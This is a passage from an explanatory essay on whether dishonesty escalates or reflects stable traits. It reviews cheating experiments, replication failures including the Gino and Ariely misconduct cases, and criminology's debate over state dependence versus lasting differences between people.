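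Dark traits also bear on the theory that the discomfort of lying wears off. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a 2026 review of research on students, describes one study where people with higher scores on any of the four traits reported fewer negative emotions when they lied. Another found that people with darker traits reported more positive emotions. A habitual liar who feels no guilt may therefore have stopped feeling it through practice, as Garrett and colleagues propose, or may never have felt much. An hour-long scan cannot show how someone felt about lying years earlier.

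### A few people tell many of the lies

Lying in ordinary life is very unevenly distributed. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said they had told none, and 5% of the participants told almost half of the lies.

A survey of a single day cannot show whether those 5% are habitual liars. If everyone told many lies on one day in twenty and none on the others, about 5% of people would still tell all of a day's lies, but they would be a different 5% each day. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

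In *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence* (2021), Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan had 632 people record their lies every day for 91 days. The participants recorded 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day if nobody missed a day. About three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day (UAB News, 2021). The most prolific 1%, who would be about six people, averaged 17 a day (beSpacific, *Research finds people lie just a little bit day-to-day*), which would be about 8% of all the lies.

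Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in daily lying, and day-to-day changes within each person explained the other 42%. On those figures, the number of lies a person tells on one day correlates at about 0.58 with the number on another day. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between two weekly averages would be about 0.91. A person's lying in one week is therefore a good guide to their lying in another, though any one day may be unusual.

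Prolific liars' daily totals varied much more than other people's, and on some days they told few lies. Mostly honest people also lied more than usual on some days. Only the 1% who almost never lied were steady. Someone who began keeping a diary in a week when they lied less than usual could therefore appear to be becoming more dishonest without having changed.

The 58% reflects more than differences in character. Someone whose job demands constant tact has reasons to lie every working day, and Levine says the demands of daily communication strongly affect how honest most people are. The figure also relies on self-reports. Some participants may have counted every polite exaggeration as a lie while others counted only serious lies, which would look like a stable difference in honesty.

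Almost 90% of the recorded lies were also white lies, such as pretending to like a present. The diary study is good evidence that people differ steadily in this kind of dishonesty, but it provides little evidence about whether people who tell many white lies are also more willing to steal or commit fraud.

### From the laboratory to school, trams and hospitals

Three groups of economists have tested whether people who cheat for small sums in experiments also misbehave elsewhere. In *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (2018), Alain Cohn and Michel André Maréchal had middle and high school students toss coins in private and paid them according to the results they reported. Students who appeared to cheat were also more likely to disrupt lessons, miss homework and be absent from school. These behaviors differ from lying for money, so the task seems to measure a broader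 willingness to break rules. It could also measure impatience or dislike of authority, either of which might lead a student both to cheat an experimenter and to skip homework.

In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2018), Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval recruited public transport passengers in France. Those who travelled without a ticket were more dishonest in the experimental tasks than those who paid. But fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly than other fare dodgers, except when the task referred to public transport. Apparently, a disposition to cheat can persist for years, but a recent punishment can weaken it, at least briefly.

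In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. Honest totals average 147, and about 95% fall within 22 points of that, so a student who reports 190 has almost certainly lied. Students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs.

Hanna and Wang then gave the task to government nurses and found that those with higher dice totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This makes it harder to dismiss the students' cheating as behavior limited to a game with no consequences.

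These studies are stronger evidence for a general disposition than repeated coin tosses are, because they compare very different acts. But all three measured relationships at roughly one point in people's lives. A nurse who has spent ten years inventing excuses for absence may have become more willing to lie about dice as a result, so a correlation between the two does not show that the disposition came first.

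### When honesty takes effort

If some people are habitually honest and others habitually dishonest, acting against the habit should take effort in both groups. Psychologists have found evidence both that honesty requires self-control and that it comes automatically. Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, describes an experiment by Speer and colleagues (2020) that offers a way to reconcile these findings.

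Participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pairs of pictures. The researchers led them to believe that each pair contained three differences and paid them whenever they said they had found all three. Half of the pairs actually had only one or two, so the researchers could tell when participants made false claims.

Participants ranged from almost completely honest to very dishonest. Just before they answered, those who cheated more showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward. Mostly honest people showed more activity in a network that other studies have linked to thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues suggest that these participants were weighing what cheating would do to their self-image.

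The inferior frontal gyrus is a brain region that helps people stop themselves from giving a habitual response. The main result was that more activity there was associated with a lower chance of cheating on a given trial among frequent cheaters, but a higher chance among mostly honest people. Speer and colleagues conclude that self-control helps people depart from their usual behaviour, whether that is cheating or honesty.

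This would explain why participants in Reis and colleagues' die-rolling study lied less when they had more letters to remember. Most of them were fairly honest, so on this account lying took effort. A group of habitual cheats might have lied more under the same memory load.

A less interesting explanation is that any unusual answer takes effort. Someone who has said yes to nearly every pair has to interrupt a routine to say no, even if the routine has nothing to do with morality. An experimenter could test this by making the honest answer differ from the common one, for example by adding many pairs that do have three differences, so that even honest people mostly said yes. Abe also notes that the brain activity did not distinguish honest people who were cheating from cheats who were being honest, so it is unclear whether the brain overrides good and bad habits in the same way.

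The experiment also doesn't show where the habits came from. A person may have arrived with a firm disposition to cheat or acquired the habit over hundreds of earlier opportunities. The same question applies to the difference between people in Reeck and Ariely's second experiment, where those who ended up cheating continuously had mostly cheated a lot from early on.

### How much the situation matters

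Dishonesty also depends on the situation. *The truth about lies* (Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments with 44,050 choices in the main laboratory tests of dishonesty, including die rolls, coin flips and matrix puzzles. It found that dishonesty varied with features of the situation, such as the size of the reward and whether lying hurt somebody else, as well as with people's age and gender. People also cheated more in laboratories than in field studies. Almost every measure showed signs of publication bias, so some of the published effects are probably too large.

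Individual studies of whether the size of the reward affects lying have given mixed results. Heck and colleagues cite two studies in which the proportion of liars hardly changed when the stakes rose substantially. Gerlach and colleagues averaged across several quite different tasks, and the size of the reward may matter in some of them but not others.

Whether the person or the situation matters more depends on which people and situations a researcher compares. By Heck and colleagues' estimates, a change in the situation that doubled everyone's odds of lying would raise an average person's chance of lying from about 25% to about 40%, as would a fall of slightly more than one standard deviation in Honesty-Humility. Larger situational effects are easy to create. In the penny-jar experiment, most of the people in the scanner cheated continuously when lying paid both partners, but hardly any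 did when it cost the adviser money, a larger difference than any personality questionnaire finds between people.

A strong situation can change how much everyone cheats without changing who cheats most. For instance, cheating may rise across a whole class when the supervisor leaves the room, while the same pupils still cheat the most and the least. So an experiment that doubles the average amount of cheating is not evidence against stable differences between people. The situation may also have had an effect even when people's cheating on two occasions is highly correlated.

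*The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour in the workplace* (Evans, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) repeated two experiments from 1996 to compare individual and situational influences directly. Participants imagined working for a company where they could inflate their expense claims. The researchers varied how interesting the work was and whether the manager and colleagues behaved ethically. The original experiments had only 138 and 154 participants. In them, Machiavellianism correlated with the intention to cheat at 0.22 and 0.24, and the manager's example correlated with it at 0.07 and 0.24.

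The replication had 2,218 participants, and a follow-up tracked the self-reported misconduct of 1,747 people over time. Machiavellianism had a moderate effect in both. The effects of the situation went in the same direction as in 1996 but varied more in size. This may partly reflect the method, because participants had their real personalities but only read a sentence about an imaginary manager, which is a weak substitute for a real one. People who readily admit to manipulating others may also more readily admit that they would cheat on their expenses.

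Outside experiments, people also choose many of their situations. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021) let some of their 2,124 participants choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose that task reported more correct answers than people assigned to it at random. Jobs with weak supervision may therefore have high rates of fraud partly because they attract people willing to commit it. The Indian students who cheated on the dice and wanted government jobs fit this pattern, although they may have wanted those jobs for other reasons.

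Selection can also make a career look like a slippery slope. Someone willing to cheat may move from a closely supervised job to one with more freedom, and then to one with control over large sums. Their thefts would grow with their opportunities, even if their willingness to steal never changed.

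## Which findings have been replicated

The evidence for stable differences between people comes from studies with thousands of participants, while many experiments on escalation had fewer than a hundred. A striking result from a small experiment is more likely to be a fluke. When researchers repeated one well-known slippery-slope experiment, they did not get the same result.

### Approving other people's exaggerations

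In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) studied people who watch someone else's cheating grow. In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of its contents. They could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

In the key rounds, the jars always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 for the last six. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups judged the same exaggerations in the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

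Gino and Bazerman compared the participants to auditors, who earn fees from the companies they are supposed to check. They suggested that people judge each new case against what they have already accepted, much as the NASA engineers did with O-ring damage.

The payment rules raise some doubt about whether participants knowingly tolerated cheating. Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they signed, but the computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10%. Signing an exaggerated $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents. People who recognised the exaggeration had almost nothing to gain by signing, so many of those who signed may have believed the estimate.

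The second study, with 74 people, supports this reading. After 12 rounds as approvers, participants made their own estimates of the jars' contents and earned money only if they were within 10% of the true amount. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. Gino and Bazerman ran two more studies and concluded that part of the effect comes from biases people are unaware of.

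Some of the published figures are puzzling. In the gradual condition, only 26% of participants approved the estimate in round 11, although the step up to $14 was no bigger than the earlier ones. In the next round, 61% approved an estimate that was nearly the same. The second study had a similar jump, from 27% to 59%. The photograph in round 11 may have made the exaggeration easier to spot, since approvals in the abrupt condition were also lowest in that round.

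The paper also reports a test on 200 decisions in the second study, but 74 people making two decisions each would make only 148. Treating the approval rates of 43% and 12% as counts out of 100 gives exactly the published statistic, 24.10. With 148 decisions, the statistic would be about 17.8, still far beyond the usual threshold for significance, so the mistake does not affect the conclusion.

### The replication and Bazerman's retreat

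Nobody seems able to check the original data for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. In the Many Co-Authors project, researchers who published with Francesca Gino report where the data for their joint papers came from. Max Bazerman reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies. He never had the raw data and does not have what is needed to reproduce the published results.

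Bazerman then took part in a direct replication, which repeats a study as closely as possible. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a 2025 report by Fong and colleagues on the first of the four studies. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, from the same atlas, records one failed replication of the original paper. In a note dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman wrote that the replication had not confirmed the original result and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

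The 2009 paper should no longer count as evidence for a slippery slope. There is no data to check, and a co-author has disowned the claims. The replication failed even though the original difference was very large, at about 0.86 standard deviations, and the replication team included someone with every reason to want the result to hold up. Still, one failed replication can't prove that gradual change has no effect on observers.

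Losing this paper's evidence mainly weakens the explanation of why auditors and supervisors fail to stop growing misconduct. Participants judged other people's estimates, so the paper did not test whether someone's own small lies lead to larger ones.

Many Co-Authors' *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless* records that Bazerman has also disowned a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu. One study in that paper found that people judge a decision as less ethical when bad luck makes it turn out badly, especially if they can identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports that the main preregistered analysis (one whose plan the researchers recorded before collecting the data) did not support the original finding.

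### The misconduct cases

The best-known scandal in dishonesty research also came to light through a failed replication. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Gino, Dan Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The paper contained two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a car insurance company.

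According to City Journal's review of Bazerman's book on the affair, Bazerman believed the finding and set out with two other colleagues to test it online, but the experiments repeatedly failed to reproduce it. The team then repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a much bigger sample, and that failed too. In 2020, all five original authors and two colleagues published six studies that did not replicate the laboratory results, according to a Data Colada post quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

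The team also released the original data, and an anonymous group of researchers found anomalies in the insurance study, which Ariely had supervised. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. The researchers who write the blog Data Colada say the study contains fabricated data, but they don't know for sure who fabricated them. Ariely denies that he did.

Data Colada later published evidence of suspected fraud in four studies Gino co-wrote. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*, one was a laboratory experiment in the same 2012 paper, so two of the paper's three studies are now under suspicion, for separate reasons.

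Harvard's investigation concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four papers (The Atlantic, 2025). For one of the studies, which had 599 participants, a forensic firm hired by Harvard compared the data behind the published result with the original file from Gino's survey account. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) argues that the comparison shows exactly how someone changed the data to produce the result. Simmons was not neutral, since Gino was suing him and the other Data Colada bloggers for defamation, but the comparison rests on files that Harvard's firm obtained.

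Gino has consistently denied any wrongdoing. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, an extremely rare step (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino had sued the university in 2023 and claimed to have found a data file that Harvard should have used. Harvard responded that Gino had fabricated the file, according to *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026).

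A federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims in November 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on her breach-of-contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

Several slippery-slope papers share an author with these cases:

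- Gino and Bazerman wrote the 2009 paper on approving exaggerated estimates.
- Ariely co-wrote the penny-jar paper with Garrett and colleagues, and the paper on continuous cheating with Reeck.
- Ariely and Mazar co-wrote the slot-machine experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which Reeck and Ariely reanalysed.

Neither Gino nor Ariely co-authored the papers reporting the puzzle experiments by Welsh and colleagues or the bribery experiments by Köbis and colleagues. The abstract of Welsh and colleagues' paper, *The Slippery Slope*, does cite a 2011 paper by Gino and Margolis as a source for the prevention-focus idea. If the 2011 paper were wrong, that idea would lose some support, but Welsh and colleagues' data would be unaffected.

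Harvard's findings concern papers published between 2012 and 2020, so they don't cover the 2009 or 2011 papers. Sharing an author with a discredited paper does not show that a paper's data are false, but it does give readers good reason to want to see the data. *It's worse than you might think* (2023), a blog post quoting press coverage of the affair, notes that a team working on a 2019 meta-analysis asked for the data behind many dishonesty studies. The team was told that the data were unavailable for ten papers with Gino as first author.

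### The Ten Commandments experiment

A finding can fail to replicate even when no one suspects fraud. In the 2008 paper that introduced the matrix task, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked some people to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read in high school. Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer matrices than those who had recalled books.

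Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment using a shared, preregistered plan. The main analysis covered 19 of them and 4,674 people. According to *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018), people who could cheat reported solving 0.11 *more* matrices after recalling the commandments (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). The largest reduction within that interval is 0.09 matrices, about a sixteenth of the original effect.

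Mazar and colleagues had used the experiment to support the explanation that people limit their cheating to protect their self-image. That explanation has lost one of its best-known pieces of evidence, but it could still be true, since recalling the commandments may be a poor way of making people think about their honesty.

The problem extends well beyond a few famous papers. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test results from 99 articles using z-curve, a method based on the strength of published results. Large studies of real effects produce many p-values far below 0.05, but when researchers run small studies and publish only the successes, the p-values tend to bunch just under 0.05. Bartoš found a low expected replication rate and signs that many studies were missing from the literature.

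### How often published claims replicate

Even without these problems in dishonesty research, we could not assume that a published result would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in Nature, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%) and in the opposite direction for another 24. The success rate falls to 49.3% when each paper is counted once, regardless of how many of its claims were tested.

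The papers by Welsh et al., Garrett et al. and Köbis et al. all date from those years. If each had an independent 50% chance of replicating, there would be a one in eight chance that all three would replicate. That figure is only a starting point and needs adjusting for what is known about each paper.

The replication rate also depends heavily on how success is defined, and the project's 13 measures gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The researchers tested only positive claims, some of which were bound to look weaker when repeated. They also had to choose studies they could feasibly repeat, and psychology made up 35% of the completed papers but only about 25% of the eligible ones. Dishonesty experiments may replicate more or less often than the average.

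The drop in effect size may be more useful for judging slippery-slope experiments. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. In an experiment with two equal groups, that corresponds to the difference between the groups shrinking from about 0.52 standard deviations to about 0.20. An 80% chance of detecting the larger difference requires about 60 people per group, while the same chance of detecting the smaller one requires about 390.

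### How much to trust each study

No slippery-slope experiment in the earlier sections had groups anywhere near that large. With *n* people in each of two groups, a difference becomes statistically significant only if it is larger than about

2 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. Welsh and colleagues had about 24 students per group in their puzzle experiment, so only a difference of about 0.58 or more could count as a finding. If the true effect were 0.20, the experiment could detect it only when chance made it look almost three times as large.

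The grades below concern only whether a similar experiment would probably find the same thing again. They don't concern what the finding means.

| Study | People | Later checks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Bazerman, approving exaggerations | 76 and 74 in the first two studies | Direct replication failed, co-author has no data | Very low |
| Welsh and colleagues, rising temptation | 73, 92 and 207 in three of four studies | Reeck and Ariely reanalysed two studies | Fairly low |
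| Garrett and colleagues, growing lies | 55 and 25 | Other tasks gave mixed results | Fairly low |
| Garrett and colleagues, brain adaptation | 25 | None known | Low |
| Reeck and Ariely, continuous cheating | 36, 78 and 79 | Rates varied widely between their own experiments | Fairly low |
| Köbis and colleagues, abrupt bribery | 86 in the first of four studies | Same direction in all four | Moderate |
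| Effron and colleagues, cheating at the end | Over 2,500 | Same pattern across several experiments | Fairly high |
| Heck and colleagues, personality and lying | 4,855 | Combined 16 studies, mostly by the same researchers | High |
| Thielmann and colleagues, consistency over time | 1,916 | Fits the personality findings | Fairly high |

Welsh and colleagues deserve some credit for finding the effect in both puzzle and dot tasks, and for having data that other researchers could examine. Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis makes it less likely that the original analysis contained a simple error, but it used data from the same participants, so it can't show whether the effect would appear in new ones. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the puzzle experiment.

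The p-values in Garrett and colleagues' penny-jar study are a reason for caution. When a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of its significant p-values should lie between 0.01 and 0.05, but three of the four main results in the penny-jar study do. Four related tests are too few to prove anything, but researchers who use z-curve treat this pattern as a warning. The evidence that the lies grew is more trustworthy than the brain findings because it comes from more people and includes the strongest of the four results.

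Among the experiments that compare gradual and abrupt temptation, Köbis and colleagues have the best-replicated result. It held up in every study, although the size of the effect is still very uncertain. If the percentages in the first study were close to the earlier example of 25% and 62%, the odds of severe bribery could plausibly be about 2 to 12 times as high in the abrupt arm as in the gradual one. All four studies also come from one team. If refusing the small bribe always prevented people from giving the large one, that would bias the comparison, and repeating the game would reproduce the bias along with the result.

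Preregistration was still uncommon when these papers appeared, so the researchers may not have fixed their analyses in advance. This possibility matters most where they had many reasonable choices, as in the brain scans, which required choosing a region, a measure of adaptation and a way to account for the size of the lie. It matters less for a simple count of how many people gave a bribe.

The large studies of personality and consistency are more reliable, but they mostly measure correlations. A preregistered repeat of the puzzle experiment would be more useful for testing the causal claim than another correlational study. If the true effect is about 0.20 standard deviations, the repeat would need about 1,170 people in total across its three arms, 16 times as many as in the original.

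## Whether an early transgression changes people or reveals them

Even if every escalation experiment replicated, people could still disagree about the cause, because state dependence (the first act changes the person) and stable heterogeneity (the first act only reveals what the person was already like) can produce very similar records of behaviour.

### Two groups that look alike

Suppose 100 people have fixed tendencies to cheat. At each opportunity, 80 of them cheat with probability 0.1 and the other 20 with probability 0.9. In the first round, 26 people cheat on average, 8 from the mostly honest group and 18 from the mostly dishonest group.

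In the second round, about 17 of those 26 people cheat again, or 65%. Of the 74 who were honest in the first round, about nine cheat, or 12%. People who cheated in the first round are more than five times as likely to cheat in the second, although nothing they or anyone else did in the first round affected later behavior. The overall cheating rate stays at 26% in every round.

Now take 100 people who all start with a probability of 0.1. The first time one of them cheats, that person's probability rises to 0.5 for good. In the second round, 50% of the first-round cheats cheat again, compared with 10% of the others, so the ratio is again about five to one. But this time the overall rate climbs, from 10% to 14% to 17.6%. In round *t* it is

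*r*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹

which reaches about 34% by the tenth round and slowly approaches 50%.

| | People who never change | People whom the first cheat changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat in round 2 after cheating in round 1 | 65% | 50% |
| Cheat in round 2 after an honest round 1 | 12% | 10% |
| Overall rate in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 26%, 26%, 26% | 10%, 14%, 17.6% |
| Rate in round 2 if nobody could cheat in round 1 | 26% | 10% |

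A rising overall rate of cheating doesn't prove that cheating leads to more cheating. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrates why by imagining that each person draws balls from an urn, where drawing a red ball stands for experiencing the event, in this case cheating. In one version, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, as in the group whom the first cheat changes. In another, the urn's contents change at random after every draw, whatever the person drew. If those changes happened to favour red, the overall rate would rise as it does in a slippery slope, but the earlier draws would not be the cause.

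To find out whether an early cheat changes people or only reveals them, an experimenter can withhold the first opportunity to cheat from a random half of the participants. Both halves then contain about the same mix of honest and dishonest people, so lasting differences between people can't produce a gap between the halves' cheating rates. In a population where people never change, both halves cheat at 26% in the second round. In a population where the first cheat changes people, the half with the earlier opportunity cheats at 14% and the other half at 10%.

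That gap of four percentage points looks small because only 10% of people took the first opportunity. Dividing one by the other gives the effect on those who did:

effect of cheating once = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.4

This is the rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The calculation works only if an early opportunity affects later behaviour solely by leading people to cheat. It can also show that this assumption is false. If the gap were 30 points and only 20% of people had cheated early, each early cheat would have had to raise the chance of a later one by 150 percentage points. That is impossible, so something other than the act would also have to affect later behaviour.

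An experimenter would need about 1,030 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap. Withholding the first ten opportunities instead of only the first would widen the gap to 26 points in the eleventh round, and about 40 people in each half would then be enough. Longer histories therefore make the experiment much more sensitive, but they also give participants more time to change for other reasons.

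### How criminologists fought over the same question

People who have committed crimes go on to commit more crime than people who haven't, and criminologists have long disagreed about why. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi made the best-known case that lasting differences between people explain it, in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990). They argued that people commit crimes because they lack self-control, which parents instil by watching their children, recognising bad behaviour and punishing it consistently. In their view, a child's level of self-control is more or less settled by about the age of eight, and a past offence predicts a later one only because the same lack of self-control produced both.

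In *Can a Leopard Change its Spots?*, Ezell and Cohen (2002) report the common objection that self-control theory is circular if researchers measure self-control by the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Research on Honesty-Humility partly avoids this problem, because even questions about modesty predict lying.

Daniel Nagin and Raymond Paternoster (1991) tested the theory on 1,163 students from nine high schools in South Carolina. The students reported thefts and break-ins over two successive periods. Most of those who admitted anything had only stolen something worth less than $10, so the study is closer to research on petty cheating than most criminology is. Students who had stolen in the first period were more likely to steal in the second, even in a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured lasting differences between students.

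The model showed almost no lasting differences between students, which is hard to believe. About 2,700 students started the study, and Ezell and Cohen suspect that those who remained were unusually alike. The model also wrongly assumed that nobody had stolen before the study began, so a student who had been stealing since the age of 12 would count as a beginner.

*Stability of Criminal Potential From Childhood to Adulthood* (Nagin and Farrington, 1992) used a longer record, the convictions of 403 males from ages 10 to 31, and reached a different result. According to Ezell and Cohen, allowing for lasting differences between people reduced the estimated effect of a conviction in the previous two years by about 62%. In related work, Nagin and Farrington found that an early first conviction no longer predicted later ones after they allowed for these differences. They concluded that the evidence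 for a real effect of past crime was limited. Ezell and Cohen disagree, because the remaining effect of a recent conviction was still clearly greater than zero.

Robert Sampson and John Laub accept that people differ but argue that crime also ruins an offender's prospects. In *A Life-Course Theory of Cumulative Disadvantage and the Stability of Delinquency*, they describe how a badly behaved child provokes harsh treatment from parents, teachers and other children, and later from courts and employers. Each reaction leaves fewer ways back to a conventional life. Many American states, for example, restricted former offenders even from working as barbers.

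Sampson and Laub tested this with records of 500 delinquent boys and 500 others of similar age, intelligence, ethnicity and neighbourhood. Delinquents who spent longer in custody as juveniles had less stable jobs as adults, even after the researchers accounted for earlier crime and heavy drinking. Men with less stable jobs committed more crime. Once the researchers accounted for job stability, the length of custody had little direct relationship with later crime, which suggests that longer custody contributed to later crime mainly by making steady work harder to find.

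This is real state dependence, but it gives little support to the psychologists' slippery slope. The damage custody does to people's prospects depends on their being caught, and participants in cheating experiments get away with it. An employee whose padded expenses nobody notices doesn't lose a job or acquire a record. Also, as with hidden losses in company accounts, one offence could lead to the next even if nobody's conscience weakened.

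Most later studies found both processes. Ezell and Cohen compare seven analyses that followed the same people over time and allowed for unmeasured differences between them. In all seven, past crime still predicted later crime, and six also found substantial lasting differences between people. Two of the seven used the same British records, so those two are not fully independent.

Some of the apparent effect of past crime also comes from age. Offending can rise during adolescence for reasons unrelated to earlier offences, which is the problem of Heckman's changing urns. In an analysis of 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958, Bushway and colleagues got almost the same result from three statistical methods. But when they allowed for the general rise and fall of offending with age, the estimated effect of an earlier police contact dropped from 1.05 to 0.61.

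Ezell and Cohen studied three samples of serious young offenders released from custody in California. People arrested at one age had more arrests at the next, even after allowing for lasting differences between people. The differences between groups of offenders also changed a great deal with age, contrary to what Gottfredson and Hirschi would predict. However, police may watch known offenders more closely, so one arrest could lead to another even if the person committed no more crimes. Studies based on people's own reports of their offences avoid this problem, and one such study, a national survey of American adolescents, also found both lasting differences between people and an effect of earlier offending on later offending.

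Mancino, Navarro and Rivers, in *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*, used psychological tests to measure some of the differences between people that earlier researchers had to infer. They found strong evidence of both lasting differences and state dependence, but only small effects of criminal experience. In such models, state dependence usually means the effect of having offended recently, and experience means the total amount of past crime. If that reading is right, their results look more like a habit that a break could interrupt than a tendency that grows with every offence.

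### What the cheating experiments varied

Researchers who study cheating can randomly assign who gets an early opportunity to cheat, but in many of their experiments they don't. Criminologists have to rely on statistical corrections because they can't randomly assign who commits a first burglary.

| Design | Examples | What the researchers varied | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual or abrupt temptation | Welsh and colleagues, Köbis and colleagues | Earlier opportunities | Whether the sequence of offers matters |
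| Stakes changed halfway | Belot and van de Ven | Earlier stakes | Whether old stakes still affect lying |
| Two decisions in either order | Rose and colleagues | Which decision came first | Whether order matters, if the analysis includes everyone |
| Different expected endings | Effron and colleagues | The opportunities people expected | Whether the future matters when the past is the same |
| Same temptation repeated | Garrett and colleagues, Reis and colleagues | Nothing about past cheating | Whether behaviour changes, for any reason |
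| Same people tested later | Thielmann and colleagues | Nothing about past cheating | Whether people are consistent, for any reason |

Welsh and colleagues' puzzle experiment comes closest to randomly withholding the first opportunity to cheat, because students in the abrupt arm had no financial reason to cheat in the unpaid rounds. Lasting differences between students could explain the higher rate of cheating in the gradual arm only if that arm happened to get more of the dishonest students. With about 24 students in each arm, that could easily happen to some extent. If a fifth of all students were habitual cheats, a random group of 24 would usually contain between one and eight of them.

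But the groups also differed in pay and in the chance to discover that nobody checked. An experimenter could remove most of these differences by paying everyone the same rising amounts but having a computer score the early rounds for half of the students, so that they couldn't cheat. Before the last round, the experimenter would show all the students that nobody could check their answers, and they would then score themselves.

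Köbis and colleagues also withheld an early opportunity for a small bribe at random, but their comparison is harder to interpret because people who refused the bribe may have been filtered out.

Outside the laboratory, people partly choose the situations they end up in. Houdek and colleagues cite evidence that dishonest people tend to stay in groups with unethical leaders, while more honest people leave, so ten years in a corrupt department may not have changed the employees who stayed.

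### What else a rising trend could mean

If lies reliably grow, as they did in the penny-jar experiment, the participants can't simply have had fixed probabilities of cheating, because the average would then have stayed flat. Something about them or their situation must have changed.

Participants who lie early may lie again later because, for example, they have learned that nobody checks. If the early lie taught them this, it did cause the later ones, but by changing their belief about detection rather than by weakening their conscience. The difference matters in other settings. Someone who has only learned that one experimenter is careless has no reason to cheat a strict employer, whereas someone with a weaker conscience should cheat more wherever detection is unlikely. People can also learn that nobody checks without cheating, by watching how the experimenter runs the session.

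Fatigue is another possible explanation, since answering honestly in the dots task requires attention. Reeck and Ariely have some evidence against it. Students who chose equal pay for both answers in the last round were correct 88% of the time, after more than 100 earlier trials, so most of them were not too tired to judge the dots. But accuracy was 73% among those who had previously cheated continuously and 90% among the rest. Although this difference was not statistically significant, only five continuous cheaters chose equal pay, which is too few to rule out fatigue as an explanation for continuous cheating.

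Boredom is harder to distinguish from cheating. A bored participant may press one key without looking, and will choose the one that pays more. Their answers will look the same as those of someone who studies the dots and lies whenever it pays more. Both take money for answers they know may be false, but the bored participant may never have decided that lying was acceptable.

Varying how many chances to cheat people expect, as Effron and colleagues did, can separate some of these explanations. Scientific American describes their experiment on overbilling, in which several hundred people graded essays while a hidden timer recorded how long they took. Those who expected seven essays overstated their time by at least 25% on the seventh, but those who expected ten waited until the tenth. Fatigue, boredom and learning can't explain that difference, because both groups had done the same work by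 the seventh essay.

Researchers can also reanalyse existing data by comparing each person's behaviour after cheating with their behaviour after being honest. Heckman recommends allowing each person a separate baseline, because pooling everyone's data exaggerates the effect of past behaviour. With only a few observations per person, though, comparing people with themselves can understate that effect.

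If a person tosses a fair coin in each of three rounds to decide whether to cheat, there are eight equally likely sequences. In six of them, the person cheats at least once in the first two rounds, so we can calculate the share of those cheats that were immediately followed by another. The average share across the six sequences is 42% rather than the true 50%, so cheating would seem to make people slightly more honest. The error shrinks in longer records, which makes this method more suitable for the 60 trials of the penny-jar task than for three rounds of puzzles.

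### People near their threshold

Lasting differences between people and their past acts can also both affect whether they cheat. In a threshold model, each person cheats once the temptation reaches a certain level. That level differs between people from the start, and cheating can change it.

If people's cut-off is the smallest amount they would cheat for, small temptations can't increase later cheating, because anyone who cheats for 25 cents would also cheat for $2.50. A slippery slope can exist only if some people find the larger theft harder to accept, so that their cut-off is the largest amount they can excuse taking.

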